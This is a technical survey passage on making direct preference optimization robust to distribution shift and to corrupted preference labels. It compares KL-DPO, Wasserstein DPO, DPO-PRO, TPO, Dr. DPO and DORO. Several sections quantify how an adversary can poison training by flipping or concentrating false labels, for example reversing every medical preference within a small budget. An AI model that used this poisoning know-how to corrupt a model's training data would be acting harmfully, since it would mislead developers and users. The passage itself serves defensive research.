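$$p\log\frac{p}{0.8}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{0.2}=0.05$$

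and p is about 0.665. If they spend everything on prompts, a group with 10% of the prompts rises to about 21%. If they spend everything on responses, they have to pay twice, because each record has two. Flattering responses that make up 10% of what the generator writes can then rise to only 17% in both positions.

Splitting the budget works well for the adversary. With 0.025 for labels and 0.025 for prompts, the preference probability falls to 0.71 and the group's share rises to 17%. Each change is about 70% as large as it would be with the full budget, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved.

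The adversary can do even more damage by concentrating the change on a few comparisons. Making one 80% preference certain to go the wrong way moves that comparison's distribution a distance of log(1/0.2), or 1.61. Only 2% of the prompts in the running example are medical, so doing this to every medical comparison adds an average distance of 0.032 across all prompts. An adversary with ρ = 0.05 can therefore reverse every medical preference and still have about a third of the allowed distance left.

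Using one KL radius to limit changes to both prompts and preferences becomes a serious problem when the developer wants protection against one particular change. Suppose, as before, that a fifth of the eventual users will ask medical questions. Moving medical prompts from 2% to 20% takes a KL radius of about 0.30. The adversary can instead use the same radius to lower every preference probability from 0.80 to 0.45. The learner then does best by rating the two responses in every pair equally, which means it learns nothing from the data. This already happens at a radius of 0.22, where the adversary can lower each preference probability from 0.80 to 0.50. So no single KL radius over the whole record can cover the medical users and still let the learner learn anything from such preferences.

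### Wasserstein DPO and KL-DPO

Xu and colleagues put one ambiguity set around the distribution of the whole record, to allow for preferences that vary with region, language, demographics and changing tastes. They build two versions of DPO, one with a Wasserstein set and one with a KL set. Solving either inner maximization exactly is impractical for a large language model, so both versions use approximations, which change what the adversary can do.

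For Wasserstein DPO they use a known result that links such sets to a penalty. With squared distances as the cost, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_i L_i+\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_u L_i\|^2}$$

where L_i is the loss on record i and ∇_u L_i measures how fast that loss changes when the record u changes slightly. The penalty is large if small edits to the text could raise the loss a lot. Text comes in discrete tokens, which can't change slightly, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents each token. A label has no embedding. The penalty therefore guards against slightly different wording and gives no direct protection against reversed labels, although labels are what the motivating story is about.

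The result is an approximation that holds when ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a difference between annotators and users does not shrink as the developer collects more data. The code adds a second approximation. Because batches on each processor are small, it penalises the squared gradient of each record instead of the root of the average squared gradient. This is an upper bound on the original penalty only if the average squared gradient is above 1, and is otherwise weaker.

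KL-DPO is simpler. The worst distribution in a KL set around the sample gives record i a weight of

$$w_i\propto \exp(L_i/\tau)$$

so the learner trains hardest on the records with the highest loss. In theory, τ follows from ρ and the current losses. Xu and colleagues set τ by hand instead, with a smaller τ corresponding to a larger radius. This means that the radius itself drifts during training as the losses change.

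In the kettle example, reversing the label raises the loss by 1.5, so with τ at 1 the reversed record gets 4.5 times the weight. Plain DPO already pushes 4.5 times as hard on that record, so the combined push is about 20 times as hard, which is harmful if the label is false. Xu and colleagues set τ much lower, at 0.005 and 0.01 for their larger models. At 0.005, a gap of 0.05 between two losses makes the weights differ by a factor of 22,000, so one record can dominate a batch of 128. If it took all the weight, the KL distance from even weighting would be log 128, or 4.85, nearly a hundred times the radius in the table above.

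KL-DPO only reweights the existing data, so it can help users whose tastes appear there as a minority, but not users whose tastes don't appear at all.

The guarantees cover the exact objectives, not these approximations. They also assume that the log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, and that every distribution in the set covers every direction of the feature space, a condition that gets harder to satisfy as ρ grows. Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters learned from n records approach the best robust parameters at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for plain DPO. At these rates, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The constant in the KL-DPO bound also contains an exponential in the largest possible loss. They attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of analysing a worst case, and it is an open question whether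 a better proof could close the gap.

They ran three sets of experiments. In the cleanest one, they trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to continue short texts, with preferences that mostly rewarded fear and slightly rewarded anger. They then tested it with rewards that shifted step by step toward anger. Plain DPO did best close to the training mix and deteriorated as the shift grew, while both robust versions stayed roughly level and overtook it. The second set used a reward model, ArmoRM, that scores separate qualities such as honesty and coherence. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on pairs of these qualities did better with either robust version than with plain DPO on all five qualities tested, including three that played no part in training.

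The third set of results is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Xu and colleagues trained three Llama models on ArmoRM's preferences and gave them six standard tests. For the 3-billion-parameter model, KL-DPO raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, from 0.55 to 0.74, and the score on hard mathematics from 0.08 to 0.19. Wasserstein DPO raised the IFEval score to 0.62 but lowered the mathematics score to 0.06. For the 8-billion-parameter model, KL-DPO raised the IFEval score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to as much as 0.24, but it lowered the score on MUSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short stories, from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36. Xu and colleagues didn't train Wasserstein DPO at that size because it needs two gradient computations per step.

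None of these six tests involves a new population of users, so they are weak evidence about preference shift. The gains may come largely from avoiding damage that plain DPO did in this setup. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with plain DPO on different data with different settings, and it scored 0.75 on IFEval and 0.20 in mathematics, about what KL-DPO achieved. They also tried Wasserstein DPO on the 1-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.48 on IFEval against 0.51 for plain DPO. In Xu and colleagues' runs, Wasserstein DPO had matched plain DPO or scored slightly higher.

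### Distrusting the label alone

One way to avoid the shared budget is to let the adversary change fewer parts of the record. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) let it change only the label probability. They argue that a set over the whole record makes the learner prepare for prompts and responses that nobody will ever see. They also argue that developers control how prompts and responses are produced and can reduce uncertainty about them with more data, whereas judges will still disagree and be inconsistent however much data is collected. The argument about judges is stronger than the one about prompts and responses, because the Olmo 3 data shows that a model can still learn a bad habit from a well-controlled source of responses.

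Their method, DPO-PRO, needs a soft score q for each pair, meaning an estimate of the probability that the first response wins. It can come from several annotators' votes, from asking a model judge repeatedly, or from a reward model's scores. The adversary may replace q with any p that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

which is a chi-squared set for a single yes-or-no outcome. The adversary always moves p against whichever response the model currently favours, so the worst case is q − √(ρq(1−q)) if the model favours the first response, and q + √(ρq(1−q)) if it favours the second, cut off at 0 and 1. The learner can put this value straight into the DPO loss. It needs no approximation and almost no extra computation.

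Suppose four out of five annotators prefer the vinegar answer, so q is 0.8, and let ρ be 0.1. The worst case for q is then 0.67. The target margin is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for plain DPO trained on the soft score, and 0.72 for DPO-PRO. With a two-to-one vote, the worst case is 0.52 and DPO-PRO's target margin is 0.07, nearly a tie. If less than about 65% of the judgements agree, the target is exactly zero. A score of 0.99 falls only to 0.96.

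When q is 0 or 1, the ambiguity set contains only q, so the adversary cannot change it. With ordinary data, where each pair has one label, DPO-PRO is therefore identical to plain DPO unless the developer first softens the labels, for example by replacing 1 with 0.95. The method protects against wrong labels only when the scores reflect uncertainty, so it treats a pair's only label as certain even if an annotator was careless or someone planted it.

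The experiments suit the method because the noise they add is visible in the scores. Kim and colleagues took soft scores from a reward model for UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and mixed each score with its opposite, which pulls the scores toward one half. They trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and measured how often the reward model scored Phi-3-mini's answers higher than the dataset's chosen answers. One baseline was Dr. DPO, an earlier method for noisy preference data.

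| Method | No noise | 30% of each score reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |
| Plain DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins on the reward-model measures at every noise level, but both baselines do better in the middle column. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead, DPO-PRO also lost to both baselines without noise and at 30% noise, and won only at 60%. The method's advantage is therefore clearest when most preferences are reversed, a situation developers would hope to avoid.

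In a second test, a language model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme whose staff can phone only a few of the enrolled women each week. With 30% noise added, the share of comparisons won by plain DPO fell from 55% to 45%, while DPO-PRO's share rose from 35% to 64%. Such a large improvement on worse data is strange and suggests that the individual figures aren't very precise.

### Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

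Jian and Yang's method, TPO, came out in October 2026 and gives each part of the data its own radius. The records fall into groups, such as types of task. One radius limits how far the mix of groups may move, another how far prompts may move within a group, and a third how many labels may change. The responses stay fixed, on the grounds that a finished dataset already contains them. The adversary can reach all three limits at once but can't trade one for another, so a higher limit for prompts no longer lets it reverse more labels.

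For groups, the distance is total variation. If the radius is 0.1, a group that makes up 3% of the data can rise to 13%, and the learner gives extra weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. For prompts, the learner searches for a small change to the prompt's embedding that raises the loss, then trains on the changed version. This search cannot change the response.

For labels, reversing costs 1, so the radius ρ_S is simply the largest probability with which the adversary may reverse a label. The DPO loss has the convenient property that reversing a label at margin m raises the loss by exactly m. The worst-case loss is therefore

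$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho_S\,\max(m,0)$$

At ρ_S = 0.05, the vinegar record's loss rises from 0.20 to 0.28. More importantly, plain DPO's loss always falls as the margin grows, whereas this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ_S)/ρ_S), which is 2.94 for a radius of 0.05 and 1.39 for 0.2. Unlike DPO-PRO, the method works with single labels, because the adversary can reverse a label even if it was unanimous or had only one vote.

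Jian and Yang tested TPO on a version of the fear and anger task, with models from the Qwen and Llama families. They changed the group mix, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, shifted the preferences from fear toward anger, and then did all three at once. In the combined test, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 82.6% of pairs correctly with plain DPO, 84.2% with Wasserstein DPO and 85.3% with TPO. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 87.4%, 86.7% and 88.3%. Scores usually varied by a little under a point between training runs, so the gain for Qwen is fairly convincing and the gain for this Llama model is less so. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained more, rising from 84.0% to 89.2% on average across the four tests.

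When each radius was used alone, the prompt radius helped more than the label radius even when only the preferences moved, which the theory doesn't predict. The Qwen model scored 85.0% with the prompt radius, compared with 83.3% with the label radius and 82.9% with plain DPO. The prompt radius also did about as well as the group radius when the group mix changed. It seems to guard against overfitting in general, so a good score under some shift doesn't show that the method models that shift correctly.

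Jian and Yang also reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels and used only the label radius. When they reversed labels at random, a method designed to correct for random flips did best. When an adversary chose the pairs with the widest reward gap, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at higher ones.

### Choosing the radius

The right radius ρ depends on what the developer is worried about. If the only concern is that a finite sample differs from the population it came from, the radius should shrink as data accumulates. Kuhn and colleagues point out that robust training then becomes ordinary training in the limit. A radius proportional to 1/√n, as in the result behind Wasserstein DPO, would fall by a factor of ten between 10,000 records and a million. If the concern is that users differ from annotators, more records from the same annotators won't help, and the radius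 has to stay as large as that difference.

A developer who knows roughly how deployment will differ from the training data can calculate a radius. The expected medical users justify a KL radius of 0.30 on prompts, but they are no reason for a large radius on labels. This calculation is useful only if the method has separate radii for prompts and labels, because a radius of 0.30 over the whole record would make the 80% preferences worthless.

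Too large a radius reduces accuracy on the users the developer already has. In Kim and colleagues' test without noise, raising ρ from 0.008 to 0.1 lowered the win rate from 32.6% to 27.2%, below plain DPO, but the same change helped by two points when 60% of each score was reversed. Jian and Yang found that the label radius has the most influence of their three and hurts when it is too large, while the group radius matters little and the benefit of the prompt radius soon levels off. The label radius does damage because, in their formula, the target margin shrinks as ρ_S grows and reaches zero at one half, where training no longer favors either response in any pair.

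Jian and Yang chose their radii by trying a range of values, from 0.001 to 0.2 for labels, and keeping whichever did best on held-out records. They acknowledge that a principled rule is still missing. The held-out records had the same group mix, prompts and preferences as the training data, so this procedure selects radii that work when nothing has shifted, and these are probably small. A few hundred records from the users a developer expects to serve would make a better test, and may be enough to choose a radius even when they are far too few to train on.

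## Errors before training and shifts after it

A developer who sets both the contamination level ε and the radius ρ to 5% is guarding against two different events. The contamination level limits how far the training data may already differ from clean data, while the radius, when used to prepare for new users, limits how far those users may differ from the training data.

Blanchet and colleagues put both events on one timeline. An honest process would produce records from a clean distribution P⋆. Damage may turn this into P̄, from which the developer's sample actually comes. The developer trains a model on the sample and releases it to users, whose distribution is P̃. Robust statistics typically assumes that the users match the clean distribution and the data doesn't. DRO typically assumes that the data is clean and the users differ from it. (Overfitting to a small sample also counts as an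 error after training, since it does its harm when the model meets new cases.)

### Who moves first

In DRO, the developer chooses a model before the adversary chooses the distribution, so the developer minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution the adversary could choose. Blanchet and colleagues call this approach pessimistic.

In robust statistics, the adversary has already moved by the time the developer sees the data, so the developer can try to undo the damage. Blanchet and colleagues describe this with a rectification set R, which contains every distribution that the clean data might have come from, given the damaged sample P̂. The developer then solves

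$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q\in R(\hat P)}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta;\,x,y_1,y_2,z)\big]$$

This is optimistic because the developer chooses the clean version of the data along with the model, settling on the version the model can fit best. The choice makes sense if clean records mostly agree with one another and damaged ones don't, since the records a good model can't fit are then the most likely to be false. Mandal and colleagues' trimmed maximum likelihood works this way, setting aside the worst-fitting records. Blanchet and colleagues offer the min–min form as a way to understand robust estimators, not as a guarantee that any particular one will work.

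### One KL set, two opposite methods

Both kinds of learner can use the same ambiguity set. In a KL set around the training data, the highest and lowest average losses come from weighting each record by

$$w_i\propto \exp(+L_i/\tau)\quad\text{(highest)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad w_i\propto\exp(-L_i/\tau)\quad\text{(lowest)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is smaller when the set is larger. KL-DPO uses the first rule. Dr. DPO uses the second, although its name is short for "Distributionally Robustifying DPO".

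The reason is a sign. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, write Dr. DPO's objective as a maximum over a KL set, just as DRO would. But what they maximise is the log-likelihood of the labels, which is the loss with its sign reversed. Maximising it over the set means finding the distribution on which the model does best. Training then minimises the loss on that distribution:

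$$L_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \exp(-L_i/\beta')\Big)$$

Here β′ plays the part of τ. The method is therefore min–min, and belongs with robust statistics.

Suppose a batch has four pairs with DPO losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, and the temperature is 1. The last column of the table also includes the weight that DPO itself gives to badly ordered pairs. That column is calculated as if the pairs were otherwise alike, so only these weights affect how strongly each pair changes the model.

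| Method | Weights on the four pairs | Last pair's share of the total push |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 53% |
| KL-DPO | 11%, 12%, 13%, 65% | 86% |
| Dr. DPO | 35%, 31%, 28%, 6% | 17% |

If somebody reversed the last label by mistake, KL-DPO trains the model mostly on that mistake. But the last pair may instead record what a real minority of users want, such as terse answers where most people like long ones, and then Dr. DPO nearly deletes their preference from the data.

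The temperature β′ controls how strongly Dr. DPO downweights pairs with a high loss. At a β′ of 2 the last pair keeps 12% of the weight, and at 0.5 it keeps 1%. The exponential of minus the DPO loss is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, so at the default β′ of 1 Dr. DPO maximises the average of those probabilities, whereas plain DPO maximises the average of their logarithms. Averaging the probabilities caps the penalty for any one label, much as the squared loss in *SquareχPO* does, so the model can fit a few pairs badly without a large increase in the total loss.

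The same temperature corresponds to sets of different sizes under the two rules, so the table doesn't quite compare two ends of one set. In a single KL set with a radius of 0.13, the average loss over these four pairs can be anywhere from 0.39 to 1.14, compared with 0.73 when the weights are equal. The last pair has 6% of the weight at the low end and 49% at the high end. Blanchet and colleagues give an approximation for the high end when the radius is small:

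$$\text{worst average loss}\approx\text{average loss}+\sqrt{2\rho\cdot\text{variance of the losses}}$$

The formula for the low end has a minus instead of the plus. (At a radius of 0.13, the two formulas give 1.11 and 0.34, which is fairly close.) So KL-DPO penalises a model for fitting some pairs much worse than others, while Dr. DPO rewards it for doing so.

To judge how likely the last pair is to be a mistake, a developer needs to know how often labels were reversed, as well as the loss. A loss of 2.0 means that the model gives the recorded label a probability of 14%. If that probability matches how often honest annotators would choose the label, and random errors reversed 5% of all labels, then about 25% of the labels with this loss are false. If random errors reversed 20% of all labels, about 61% are.

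More information about the pair would help distinguish a slip from a deliberate choice. If a second annotator disagrees with the first, a slip is more likely. If several people from one region all make the same unusual choice, they probably mean it. Datasets such as HelpSteer3, with three or more ratings per pair, contain some of this evidence, but a method that receives only one label and one loss per pair can't use it.

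Wu and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as optimising against the worst case, and support this with a theorem that, with enough data, the Dr. DPO loss is an upper bound on the loss under an "ideal" distribution in which the pairs are correctly ranked. But the proof uses the log-likelihood where the theorem needs the loss, and correcting the sign turns the upper bound into a lower one. The four pairs give a counterexample. Their Dr. DPO loss is 0.53, but if all four labels are right and each pair stands for a quarter of the population, the ideal distribution is the data itself, where the loss is 0.73. The theorem therefore gives no protection against a bad case, although the method can still be good at ignoring false labels.

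### Dr. DPO with reversed labels

Wu and colleagues tested that ability directly by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's HH dataset, which has about 170,000 dialogues with preferences about helpfulness and harm. They reversed between 0% and 40% of the training labels at random, then measured how often the trained model's ranking of the two responses in a test pair matched the recorded preference. One baseline, rDPO, is a version of DPO that corrects the loss for random flips.

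| Training labels reversed | Plain DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.4% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 60.6% | 62.7% |
| 40% | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Dr. DPO beats plain DPO by 2.6 to 4.1 points at every noise level. Its accuracy with 20% of the labels reversed is slightly higher than plain DPO's with none reversed. In a separate test on film reviews, lowering plain DPO's own parameter β didn't make up for the damage from noise. Wu and colleagues also found that the best β′ gets smaller as the noise grows. The theory predicts this, because more false labels call for a larger set.

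They also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the responses that the dataset's annotators preferred. Plain DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% with the original labels to 49.0% with 40% reversed, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. Reversing labels shouldn't make a model better, so differences of a few points in these win rates probably mean little. In a run with the larger Llama 2 13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, rDPO 60.5% and plain DPO 59.1%.

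The gain with no added flips could mean, as Wu and colleagues suggest, that the original labels already contain mistakes. They note that rDPO's inventors got better results on the same dataset when they assumed that 10% of the labels were wrong. But a bounded loss may also help in other ways, such as by making the model less likely to memorise hard pairs.

The comparison with rDPO isn't settled either, because a correction for random flips did best in Jian and Yang's test with random reversals. Such a correction should have the advantage when the flips are random and the developer knows their rate. Dr. DPO needs a value for β′ but not the flip rate.

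All of these results concern errors introduced before training. The test pairs come from the same annotators as the training pairs, so no shift takes place, and average accuracy would barely drop if the method harmed a small group. The results give developers who want to discard careless labels a reason to try Dr. DPO, but they are no evidence that it will serve users with unusual tastes. The weights suggest that it will serve those users worse than plain DPO does.

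### Does a set around damaged data protect the model?

The argument that worst-case training also deals with damage that has already happened has four steps, shown here for a contamination level of 5%.

1. Contamination moved at most 5% of the probability, so the total variation distance between the clean distribution and the damaged one is at most 0.05.
2. The distance is the same in both directions. An ambiguity set with a radius of 0.05 around the damaged distribution therefore contains the clean one.
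3. The worst loss over the set is at least as high as the loss on any distribution inside it, including the clean one.
4. So if training makes the worst loss small, the model's loss on clean data is small as well.

Each step is correct, except that a finite sample requires some extra radius. A version for KL sets also works under Huber contamination, where the clean distribution lies within a KL radius of log(1/0.95), or 0.051, of the damaged one. If the adversary can also remove records, the KL distance may be infinite and the second step fails.

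The conclusion depends on reducing the worst loss over the set, which contains much more than the clean distribution. The set extends just as far in the opposite direction, to distributions with twice the damage, so the learner has to keep its loss low on those too.

Suppose honest annotators favour the better response 82% of the time in one kind of comparison. A bad source supplies 5% of the labels and always picks the worse response, so the observed rate is 77.9%. Let the set contain every rate within five percentage points of that, from 72.9% to 82.9%.

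| Learner | Rate it fits | Margin in favour of the better response | Loss on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case (min–max) | 72.9% | 0.99 | 0.494 |
| Plain DPO | 77.9% | 1.26 | 0.477 |
| Best case (min–min) | 82.9% | 1.58 | 0.472 |
| One that sees only clean labels | 82.0% | 1.52 | 0.471 |

The guarantee holds, since the min–max learner's loss on clean data is below its worst loss over the set, 0.584. But plain DPO, which has no protection, does better on clean data. The false labels already lower the rate by four points, and worst-case training lowers it by another five.

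The best-case learner comes close to the truth here because the false labels went against the majority. If the data had been clean, it would have fitted 87% instead of 82% and become overconfident. If future users favour the better response only 73% of the time, the worst-case learner predicts their preferences correctly.

### The case for outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) gives the most careful version of the four-step argument. In its setting, every record may have shifted slightly from its correct value, and an adversary has also replaced a fraction ε of the records with arbitrary ones. Both corruptions happen before training, and the goal is a model that performs well on the clean distribution.

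An ordinary Wasserstein set works poorly here. If 5% of the records lie 1,000 units away from the clean data, the Wasserstein distance is about 50. A set large enough to contain the clean distribution also lets the adversary move every clean record by 50 units. Nietert and colleagues use a different distance, which excludes the fraction ε of the mass that contributes most to the total and measures the rest. The distant records no longer count, so the radius has to cover only the small movements.

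They also exclude from the set any distribution too spread out to be plausible clean data. For example, the learner may assume the clean records have variance of at most 1 in every direction.

Their main result bounds the excess risk, which is how much worse the learned model does on clean data than the best available model. If the best model's loss changes gradually as a record moves, then under this variance assumption the excess risk is of order

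$$\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}$$

where d is the number of dimensions of the data. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. They also point out that, in some simple regression problems, contamination can make the excess risk of ordinary Wasserstein DRO infinite. So a set around damaged data can come with a real guarantee about clean data if the developer designs the set for the purpose. The method does need some inside knowledge. To match these bounds efficiently, the developer has to know roughly how far ordinary records have moved, and either the contamination level or how widely the clean data varies.

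### Three objections

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that distributionally robust optimization is the wrong tool for contaminated training data. They think it suits a developer who has clean data but expects some unusual cases among future users.

They object first to the dependence on dimension. At a contamination level of 5%, √(dε) is 0.7 for ten dimensions and 14 for the 4,096 numbers a language model might use to represent a text. This is a serious drawback, but Nietert and colleagues prove a better bound, of order ρ + √(kε), for cases where the best model's loss depends on only k combinations of the features. These cases include linear models with one score per record, the kind that Li and colleagues study. The objection is therefore strongest for models that use many features in complicated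 ways, as language models do.

Their second objection concerns estimating a mean with squared loss, the basic task of robust statistics. For a common type of Wasserstein distance, the worst loss in the set is infinite, because an adversary can move a tiny amount of mass extremely far while barely increasing the distance. This argument applies to a version of the method without the limit on spread. It is a weak criticism of what Nietert and colleagues proposed, because the original definition has that limit and its theory excludes losses that grow this fast relative to the distance.

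The third objection matters most for preference data. If the radius for small movements shrinks to zero, only contamination is left, and the method ought to turn into ordinary robust estimation. Li and colleagues prove that, without the limit on spread, it turns into something close to the opposite. The learner minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\big(\text{average loss of the worst } 1-\varepsilon \text{ of the data}\big)+\varepsilon\cdot\big(\text{highest possible loss}\big)$$

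The first average is a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). To compute it, the learner drops the records that the model fits best and averages the losses of the rest. With the four pairs and ε at 25%, the learner drops the pair with a loss of 0.2 and gets 0.9. A trimming method drops the pair with a loss of 2.0 and gets 0.3.

Nietert and colleagues can reply that their limit on spread is there to prevent this kind of excess. That is a good answer for prompts or responses unlike anything in the clean data, but it is less convincing for labels, since reversing the label on an ordinary pair hardly changes the data's spread. The adversary in the set can still concentrate on pairs where the model disagrees with the label, including the falsely labeled ones.

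### DORO: drop the worst records, then prepare for the worst

Some methods treat damage and shift as two separate problems. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) introduced an early one, DORO ("distributional and outlier robust optimization"), after finding that DRO did worse than ordinary training on some real datasets and that its accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass through the data to the next.

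To find out why, they used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They repeatedly trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 records with the highest loss, until they had discarded 1,000 of the 5,049 training records. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining records. They then reversed 20% of those records' labels, which hurt ordinary training slightly and DRO badly.

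DORO builds the removal into training. For each batch, it sorts the records by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. The developer also chooses α, the size of the smallest group the model should serve well. In the CVaR version, training concentrates on the worst-fitting fraction α of the remaining records.

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, on celebrity photographs (CelebA) and on online comments labeled for toxicity (CivilComments). The table shows each model's lowest accuracy on any demographic or other group.

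| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO (CVaR) | DORO (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The improvement on CelebA is large, though uncertain by about three points either way. Zhai and colleagues picked the best version of each model using validation data with group labels. They found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels, so a developer who doesn't know the groups should expect a smaller improvement.

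The theory assumes Huber contamination and that high losses are rare on clean data. Under the weakest version of the assumption about losses, the CVaR version has an error of order √ε, with a constant that grows as the smallest group shrinks. But the guarantee applies to an exact solution, which the batch-by-batch procedure may not find.

Li and colleagues show how the procedure can fail. Suppose a learner wants the mean of data with 10,000 independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Nearly every clean point is then about 100 units from the centre. An adversary places 5% of the points at a single spot, also 100 units from the centre. The learner starts from the overall average, which these points have shifted 5 units toward themselves. They are therefore 95 units from the estimate, while the typical clean point is still about 100 away. So DORO drops clean points on the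 far side, and the next estimate moves closer to the adversary's points.

DORO also depends on false records having higher losses than records from the group it is meant to protect. With the four pairs and ε at 25%, it drops the last pair, whatever the reason for its high loss. DRO can then safely concentrate on the other three if the dropped pair is a mistake, but the method fails to protect the minority if that is where the pair came from.

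### Separate limits for damage and shift

Li and colleagues' own method treats training corruption and later distribution shift separately. A strong adversary corrupts a fraction ε of the training data, and the users' distribution may later lie up to a Wasserstein distance ρ from the clean distribution. The ambiguity set is therefore centred on the clean distribution, even though the learner never receives clean data. The problem becomes ordinary learning from contaminated data when ρ is zero and ordinary DRO when ε is zero. Li and colleagues treat these two cases as basic checks that any combined method should pass.

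Their solution relies on a known result about linear models. Let x be a record's features, w the model's weights and w·x its score. If the loss is convex in the score and never changes faster than ζ times the score, then the worst loss over the set is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\star}\big[L(w;x,z)\big]+\rho\,\zeta\,\lVert w\rVert$$

The second term protects against shift and depends only on the size of the weights, so false records can't inflate it. With a KL set, the corresponding term depends on the variance of the losses, which a few false records can greatly increase.

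The first term is an average over clean data, which the method estimates from damaged data using robust mean estimation. At each training step, it computes every record's gradient and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It then down-weights the records whose gradients lie furthest out in that direction, and repeats until it has removed enough weight. This differs from dropping the records with the highest losses, and it would catch the cluster of false points on which DORO fails, because placing 5% of the data at one distant spot greatly increases the variance in that direction.

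Li and colleagues prove that the resulting worst-case loss is within order √ε of the best possible, where ε is the contamination level. At 5% contamination, √ε is about 0.22, ignoring factors for the spread of the features and the size of the best weights. The bound doesn't grow with the number of features, d, but the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to d/ε. With 1,000 features, that is about 20,000 records, ignoring constants, which is twice as many as in the running example.

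The guarantee requires the clean features to have bounded variance in every direction, but it assumes nothing about the labels. The adversary can therefore corrupt prompts, responses and labels before training. The shift after training is more limited, because features can move within the set but every label stays fixed.

Neither DORO's experiments nor Li and colleagues' theory deals with preference data, but some of the theory would carry over to a simple reward model. Let x be the difference between the two responses' features, as computed by a frozen language model, and let w be the weights that turn features into a reward. The Bradley–Terry loss is then logistic regression, which the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't cover DPO, or a reward model that trains the whole network, because their losses aren't convex in the weights. Even in the simple case, the protection covers new kinds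 of prompts and responses but not a change in what people prefer, the shift Xu and colleagues designed KL-DPO for.

Developers can get part of the same separation more simply. They could correct the labels for a known flip rate and then reweight whole groups of prompts, instead of individual records, to match the users they expect. If medical questions go from 2% to 20% of the total weight, true and false medical labels are scaled up equally. The correction should come first if DRO chooses the groups by their average loss, because flipped labels raise that loss. If a model has a margin of 3 on every pair in a correctly labeled group, reversing 5% of the labels raises the group's average loss from 0.05 to 0.20. DRO could then give the group more weight as if its users had been neglected.

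## Wrong labels, from honest mistakes to deliberate flips

The harm from false labels depends on how they are arranged as well as how many there are. In a close comparison, for example, honest annotators might favour the better response 52% of the time, while 5% of the labels are unreliable.

If the unreliable labels are random flips, almost nothing happens. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, give the formula for a true preference probability p and a flip rate ε:

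$$p_{\text{observed}} = p + \varepsilon\,(1-2p)$$

With these numbers, 0.52 becomes 0.518. Random flips move every preference closer to a tie but never reverse one if the flip rate is below 50%, so a developer with enough labels still learns which response most people prefer.

If the 5% come from a source that always picks the worse response, the share of labels favoring the better response falls to 0.95 × 0.52, or 0.494, and the model learns the wrong winner. This source changes only 2.6% of the labels, because honest annotators would have picked the worse response 48% of the time anyway.

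The same budget can also overturn clear preferences if it is concentrated. When all the bad labels fall on a tenth of the prompts, they make up half of the labels there, and a preference of 0.80 on those prompts drops to 0.40. An adversary who reads the honest labels first and reverses only those that favour the better response can lower preferences further, from 0.52 to 0.47 across the dataset or from 0.80 to 0.30 on a tenth of the prompts.

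### Six causes and the assumptions that fit them

| Cause | Effect on the labels | Assumption that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Slips of attention | Every label has the same chance of being reversed | Random flips |
| Hard comparisons | Reversals cluster on close calls | A flip probability that depends on the pair |
| Real disagreement | Each label is right for the person who gave it | Separate groups, or an ambiguity set around the label probabilities |
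| Shared bias | All annotators lean the same way, for example toward longer answers | An ambiguity set around the label probabilities, or an explicit model of the bias |
| Strategic voting | Some annotators exaggerate in order to steer the model | Huber contamination of the labels, with ε set to those annotators' share |
| Chosen flips | Someone with the finished file reverses the labels that matter most | Strong contamination of the labels |

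Real disagreement is on the list because a method that expects one right answer treats a minority's honest choices as errors.

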